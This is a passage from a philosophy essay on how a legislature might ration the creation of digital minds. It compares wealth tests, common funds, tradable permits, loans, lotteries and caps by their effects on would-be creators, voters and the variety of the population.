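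Tom's best complaint about the makeup of the future population is his earlier objection to the power of the ten, which holds even if they use that power well. The legislature can answer that Tom had an equal vote in electing it, and that it chose the wealth test on behalf of all the citizens. This is a good answer as long as the citizens can change their minds.

### Seven generations later

Suppose each generation has a thousand members and dies after the next is made. Ten members of each generation happen to be rich enough to make new minds, and each makes a hundred, who take after their maker. Two minds picked at random from the first new generation have a 99 in 999 chance, or about 9.9%, of having the same maker. In later generations, two minds with different makers may still take after the same original citizen, because their makers do. After t generations, the chance that two minds take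 after the same citizen is 1 − 0.901^t, which is 19% after two generations, 52% after seven and 88% after twenty. Under equal permits, if every mind makes one successor, each of the thousand citizens would still have exactly one mind who takes after them.

Real minds would learn from their neighbours and change, which could slow or even reverse the narrowing. If each of the ten fortunes stayed in its own line, there would always be ten kinds of mind. But wealth would probably not go to minds at random. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if nobody regulates this kind of evolution, whatever reproduces best in the very short run will override the values of existing electorates. Under a wealth test, the minds who reproduce best would be those who are good at making money and like spending it on more minds.

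Just after the first thousand minds appear, 1,010 of the 2,000 people alive would also have existed under equal permits. These are the citizens and the ten minds the rich would have made anyway, and they could complain because they can compare their society with the one they would otherwise have had. When the citizens die, only the ten minds can do this. By the next generation there may be nobody who can, since different makers would have made different minds. Temkin quotes Parfit's remark that the identities of people in the further future "can be very easily affected". From that generation on, anyone who regrets the narrowness of her society probably owes her existence to the rule that caused it.

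Most people born into a less varied population may not regret the loss of variety. They will not miss a language they have never heard, and on Scheffler's account they should feel unusually at home with the future, since the people who come after them will be so much like them. A few might say that everyone has a right to grow up among a decent range of ways to live. That complaint doesn't depend on a comparison, so it could hold, but only if the range became very poor, and a society with ten kinds of people might be varied enough to satisfy the right. Someone who thinks variety is good in itself can regret its loss at any time, though not on anyone's behalf.

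The people best placed to object are therefore those alive at the start, when the population has lost little of its variety. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially changes that could remove the will to reverse them. A rule that gradually fills a society with people who are happy to resemble one another could be such a change.

Poor minds in the seventh generation will exist whatever the legislature does next, so if they want to make minds of their own and can't afford to, they can complain about the rule that will produce the eighth generation, just as Rosa complained about the rule that produced the first. But none of them can complain that nobody speaks Rosa's grandmother's language by then.

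## Which changes to the rule would answer which complaint?

A legislature could keep the endowment requirement but change who pays the endowments, who may create minds, or how many each person may make. If making only one of these changes leaves someone with nothing to object to, their complaint about the wealth test was probably about whatever the legislature changed.

### A common fund

The equal-permit rule pays endowments from a common fund but also limits each citizen to one mind, so it doesn't show what the fund alone would achieve. Suppose instead that a fund endows one mind for each of the 990, while the ten may still make as many as they can pay for.

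If a levy on the ten pays for the fund, each gives up 9,900 units and has 2,100 left, enough to make 21 minds. If the minds are loyal, the ten would control 220 of the 2,200 votes, or 10%. If the money comes from somewhere else, such as oil under public land, each of the ten keeps 12,000 units and can make 120 minds. With loyal minds, they would then control 1,210 of the 3,190 votes, or about 38%.

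The fund answers Rosa's complaint about access, because she gets to create her new mind in both cases. It does much less for Tom, whose complaint shrinks mainly when the levy takes money that the ten would have spent on more minds.

The case for paying Rosa's endowment resembles one that Ronald Dworkin made for public spending on the arts. As Meijers explains, Dworkin thought the arts give people goods such as a shared cultural language, which a liberal state can value without deciding how anyone should live. The arts therefore qualify for support if there is too little of them, or if only a lucky few have access. Meijers wants to show that procreation qualifies too. The ten are a lucky few, but he points out that Dworkin's argument doesn't establish that the state must pay, or how much. *What Do We Owe to Poor Families?* describes a duty that falls on a whole generation, which is a reason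 to share the cost. Tom could pay his share in money without ever making a mind.

### Boulding's market in births

The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a different way to limit numbers in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964). Each girl, as she approached maturity, would receive certificates entitling her to have about 2.2 children, or whatever number would keep the population steady. The unit would be the "deci-child", and a woman who had collected ten of them could legally have one child. She would start with 22, so she could have two children and sell the remaining two units, or buy eight more and have a third child. (Boulding thought that men could be left out, or that everyone could receive eleven or twelve units.)

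He expected rich women and those who especially liked children to buy, and poor women, nuns and unmarried aunts to sell. He thought this would gradually make incomes more equal, because the rich would have many children and become poor, while the poor would have few and become rich. If the price rose very high, he would have offered grants to deserving people who could not afford children.

Boulding's argument depends on his guess that the rich would buy from the poor. But many rich people want few children, and if poorer people want more, the money will go from the poor to the rich.

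De la Croix and Gosseries (2009), in *Population Policy Through Tradable Procreation Entitlements*, put the idea into an economic model with two kinds of permit. A government that wants fewer births can require an allowance for each child, while one that wants more can require people with fewer children than the target to buy exemptions from people with more.

In the model, such a scheme affects redistribution in three ways, and the most important here is through trade. Suppose each person receives *a* allowances, has *n* children and can trade allowances at a price *p*. She gains *p*(*a* − *n*), so she receives money if she has fewer children than her allotment and pays if she has more. Whether the market helps the poor therefore depends on whether they end up with fewer children than the rich.

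De la Croix and Gosseries find that allowances benefit the rich when they are cheap and the poor when they are expensive enough. Suppose raising a child takes a tenth of a parent's working time, which costs 1 unit to a parent who earns 10 and 10 units to one who earns 100. Better-paid parents often have fewer children and spend more on each, and an allowance costing a tenth of a unit will hardly change that, so the poor buy from the rich. But if an allowance costs 10 units, a child becomes eleven times as expensive for the poorer parent and only twice as expensive for the richer one. The poorer parent then cuts back much more and sells her spare allowances.

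Boulding was right that the rich pay the poor when permits are expensive, but the poor then profit because the high price leads them to have fewer children. When permits are cheap, the poor have the children and pay the rich for permits. Exemptions avoid this dilemma because the rich, who tend to have fewer children, buy them from poorer parents, who get both the children and the money.

The scheme also affects schooling. In the model, a policy to raise births lowers the average education of the next generation, and a policy to limit births raises it. If each additional child costs more, parents have a reason to have fewer and to spend more on educating each.

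The initial allotment of permits also matters. De la Croix and Gosseries find that if a worldwide scheme gave countries permits in proportion to their existing birth rates, population control could redistribute even more than it would with equal allotments. Poor countries tend to have higher birth rates, so they would have more permits to sell. For digital minds, the same principle would have the opposite effect, because Victor and his friends would receive most of the permits if they had made the first minds.

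Boulding's guess about who would buy permits is more likely to hold for digital minds than for children. Running a file takes almost no time, so a mind that needs no upbringing costs Rosa and Victor the same. Her low wages give her no advantage, and he has far more money. If minds had to be raised, she would lose less in wages than he would by raising one, and she might keep her permit.

### The 990 sell

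Suppose the legislature adopts the equal-permit rule, including the levy, but lets citizens sell their permits. Each permit comes with its endowment of 100 units, so whoever buys one can make a mind at no further cost. After the levy, the ten have 2,000 units each. If the 990 all sell, each of the ten buys 99 permits and can pay at most about 20 units for each.

| | Wealth test | Equal permits, no trade | Trade at 10 units | Trade at 20 units |
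|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds the ten make | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Each of the ten keeps | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,010 | 20 |
| Each of the 990 keeps | 50 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| The ten's share of the vote, with loyal minds | 50.5% | 1% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

At 20 units, Boulding's prediction comes true to an extreme degree, and the ten end up poorer than the people who sold to them. But they still make every mind, as they would under the wealth test, and if those minds are loyal, the ten can vote to get their money back.

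Rosa objected that the law stopped her from making a mind because she was poor. It no longer does, since she could have made one for free. If she sells her permit, she presumably prefers the money. One can still say that she sold because she had only 50 units and the rent was due, and that a richer woman would have kept her permit. That is a fair worry, but it applies to most of what poor people sell, and she is better off with a permit she can sell than with no permit.

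If the permit came without an endowment, the ten would pay no levy and would instead endow the minds themselves. After trade at the same price, everyone would have as much money as in the table. But Rosa, with 50 units, could not afford to use her permit, so she could only sell it. The payment would compensate her for being excluded but would not enable her to create a mind.

Tradable permits with endowments may therefore be fair to would-be creators and leave the makeup of the population the same as under the wealth test. If that makeup still seems objectionable, the objection can't have been about Rosa's exclusion.

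The trade hasn't helped Tom as a voter either. If being permanently outvoted by the ten would be as bad for each of the 990 as losing 30 units, they would all be better off if none of them sold, since each seller gets 10. But if everyone else is selling, Tom can't stop the ten from outvoting him by keeping his permit. At least ten people would have to keep and use their permits to deny the ten an outright majority, and even then the ten could have half of the votes. The price pays Tom for his own permit but doesn't compensate him for the harm that the other 989 sales do to him.

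So the 990 might sensibly vote to ban a trade that each of them would make if it were legal. We ban the sale of votes in the same way. The economist James Tobin remarked that any good graduate student could prove that buying and selling votes would benefit both sides, and that democracy depends on forbidding it anyway. *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (Dimand 2003) describes Tobin's wider programme, which combined cash for the poor with equal shares of essential commodities, distributed outside the market. Rosa should be free to sell her permit if it is like the right to buy a boat. But if it gives her a part in deciding who joins the electorate, it is more like a vote, and there is a case for making it impossible to sell.

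Another objection to the market is that it corrupts people by encouraging them to think of the chance to have a child as something they can be bribed to give up. The philosopher Michael Sandel bases his case against many markets on corruption, not fairness. Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* replies that this gives little guidance about which markets to allow, apart from a few goods, such as friendship, that a sale destroys. A permit isn't one of those goods, because Ada would be just as much a person if Victor had bought the permit, and he might be just as fond of her. Tom's complaint is about how much the buyers can buy.

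That suggests the trouble comes from unequal wealth more than from trade. The economist Martin Weitzman compared prices with rationing as ways of getting a scarce good to the people who need it most. Prices tend to favor people with more money, while equal rations ignore differences in need. He found that prices do better when people's wants differ a lot and their incomes do not, and that rationing does better when wants are similar and incomes are unequal. Among citizens with equal wealth, there would be little wrong with Tom selling his permit to someone who wanted two minds. But even after the levy, the ten are forty times as rich as everyone else.

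### Loans

A legislature that doesn't want to tax anyone could let Rosa borrow the endowment. If she repaid the loan herself, it would resemble a student loan, and she would bear the cost of her own choice. But she has little to repay it with, so a lender would probably want repayment from the new mind's earnings.

Robin Hanson defends a similar arrangement for human children in *Robust Efficient Fertility*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks almost everyone born in a rich country today would be willing to pay more to exist than it costs to create them. He argues that if parents could make their children repay them, as a debt or a share of income, more children would be born, and parents and children would both gain. He admits that most people find this morally abhorrent.

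Since children can't agree to such a deal before they exist, he proposes a betting market. Parents would publish the terms, and anyone could bet on whether the child, as an adult, would say they would have preferred not to exist. The deal could go ahead if the bets implied a chance below 10%. He chose that cutoff because he finds it hard to believe that a regretted existence is typically more than nine times as bad as a welcome one is good.

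This is a poor test for Rosa's mind, whom we can call Nell. Someone can be glad to exist and still object to being born in debt, just as the 14-year-old's son might be glad of his life and still think his mother should have waited. A maker who can edit the mind's file can also make regret impossible. The market would then correctly predict no regret and approve the deals that most need scrutiny.

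How much Nell can save also matters. Suppose she starts with a loan of 100 units at 5% interest. If she can save 10 units a year, she pays it off in about 14 years. If she can save only 6, it takes about 37, and if she can save 5 or less, she never clears the debt. If copying had pushed wages down to the cost of a machine's upkeep, she would have nothing to save. Shulman and Bostrom warn of economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds and give their hardware to newer ones that earn more. A lender who could seize Nell's computer when she fell behind might erase her for the same reason.

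Nell would have 100 units and owe 100, so her net worth would be zero, the same as under free creation. She would have some cash in an emergency, but the loan would satisfy the endowment requirement only on paper. Victor's minds would start with 100 units and no debt. The loan gives Rosa what she wanted by shifting the disadvantage of being poor from her to Nell, who had no chance to refuse it.

Rosa could reply that Nell would not have existed without the loan, which may be a good answer if Rosa had no other way to raise the money. It is a bad answer from the legislature, because a common fund could have let Rosa make the same mind from the same file with no debt.

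Hanson points out that governments already do something like this, because every new citizen inherits a share of the public debt. The comparison has some force. But new citizens also inherit roads and schools, and they share the debt with everyone else, whereas Nell would owe hers because her maker was poor.

He then suggests a gentler version, in which the government gives parents a right to a fixed percentage of their child's future taxes, which they could sell to raise money. The child would pay no more tax than anyone else and would owe nothing if she earned nothing, so Nell would have no complaint. But the right would have to be worth 100 units. If Nell paid a fifth of her wages in tax, and Rosa sold a right to a quarter of that, Nell would have to earn 100 units a year to give an investor a 5% return.

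Investors would more readily pay for a mind who practised contract law than for one whose main talent was singing Rosa's grandmother's songs. Private lenders would have the same bias, so loans would let more people create minds but would favour the kinds of mind that make money.

### Lotteries

A lottery for permits gives every citizen the same chance, so Rosa cannot say that her poverty kept her out. Whether it answers Tom's complaint depends on the size of the prizes. Ten prizes of a hundred permits would leave the population as narrow as the wealth test does, and the winners might still control elections. Each citizen would have had a 1% chance of winning, but an equal chance of dominating other people does not give citizens equal influence. If each prize were one permit, nobody would gain much power.

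Lotteries make the most sense when there aren't enough permits for everyone. Suppose the fund can endow only 100 minds. The legislature could draw 100 names and give each winner a permit. On average, one of the ten rich citizens would win.

It could also use Boulding's unit and give every citizen a tenth of a permit, so that any ten citizens could make a mind together. Conly (2015) recommends something similar for humans in *Overpopulation and the Right to Childbearing*. She argues that when a growing population would greatly harm others, equality gives people a claim to have one child but no more. She allows one child for every two parents, who need not be a couple, and concedes that this makes having a child harder for people without a partner of the other sex. She first preferred two children for every two parents, but decided that this would make the population grow too much.

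Sharing a digital mind would be easier, since ten friends only have to agree on a file. Sharing would also help small groups, such as the 30 speakers of the dying language, who could pool their shares and make three minds who spoke it. In the lottery, they would also win three permits on average, but they would have about a 4% chance of winning none. Someone with an unusual idea and no one to pool shares with would do better in the lottery.

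Neither scheme survives trade. If winners could sell their permits, or citizens could sell their tenths, the ten would probably buy them.

### Caps

If the legislature kept the wealth test but also capped each person at making one mind, the ten would make ten minds and the 990 would make none. If those minds were loyal, the ten would have 20 of 1,010 votes, or about 2%. The cap answers Tom's complaint about his vote but does nothing for Rosa. It also cuts the number of new minds from 1,000 to ten, which anyone who thinks happy lives make the world better will regret.

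Conly would discourage extra births with taxes or fines, set on a sliding scale so that they did not burden the poor more than the rich. A flat fine of 20 units would cost Rosa 40% of her savings and Victor almost nothing. But even a sliding scale may not stop someone as rich as Victor. If the fine for each mind after the first were 1% of the maker's wealth, Victor would pay 120 units plus the endowment, and he could still make 55 minds. If the other nine did the same, they would control about 36% of the vote. Such fines might discourage parents, who have other uses for their money, but they would not stop someone who wanted to buy an election.

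A strict cap has its own loophole. Victor could pay Rosa to run his file under her name, just as landowners once put property in the names of men who would vote for them. Meijers's definition of a procreator would help, because it counts the person whose wish to create a new life leads to the act and excludes the doctor and the surrogate. Under that definition, Victor would be the mind's procreator. But a court might struggle to tell whether Rosa was working for Victor or simply liked his file.

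A cap can also make trade in permits safer. Suppose each citizen receives a permit with an endowment, may sell the permit, and may make no more than five minds. Tom can sell his permit to somebody who wants a second mind. The ten can make at most 50 minds, which gives them 60 votes in 2,000, or 3%, and the thousand minds must have at least 200 makers. Conly mentions the worry that people who have extra children free ride on the restraint of people who have none, but Tom's buyer would at least have paid him for his restraint.

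The table shows how each of the main rules bears on the four possible victims and on the impersonal objection about the makeup of the population. Uncreated minds have no complaint under any rule. "Overload" means that a maker has more dependants than he can look after. Under any of these rules, a maker could wrong a mind by making it devoted to him, so the table leaves that out.

| Rule | Would-be creators | Uncreated minds | Created minds | Existing voters | Makeup of the population |
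|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth test | Shut out if poor | None | Overload | Swamped if minds are loyal | Narrow |
| Fund for the poor, no cap | Answered | None | Overload | Partly answered | Wider |
| Equal permits, no trade | Answered | None | Answered | Answered | Wide |
| Tradable permits with endowments | Answered, or paid for | None | Overload | Swamped if minds are loyal | Narrow |
| Tradable permits, at most five minds each | Answered, or paid for | None | Mostly answered | Mostly answered | Fairly wide |
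| Loans the new mind repays | Answered if lenders agree | None | Debt they never chose | Partly answered | Tilted towards high earners |
| Lottery, one permit per prize | Answered | None | Answered | Answered | Wide |
| Lottery, a hundred permits per prize | Answered | None | Overload | Swamped if minds are loyal | Narrow |
| Wealth test with a cap of one | Shut out if poor | None | Answered | Answered | Narrow, but very few new minds |
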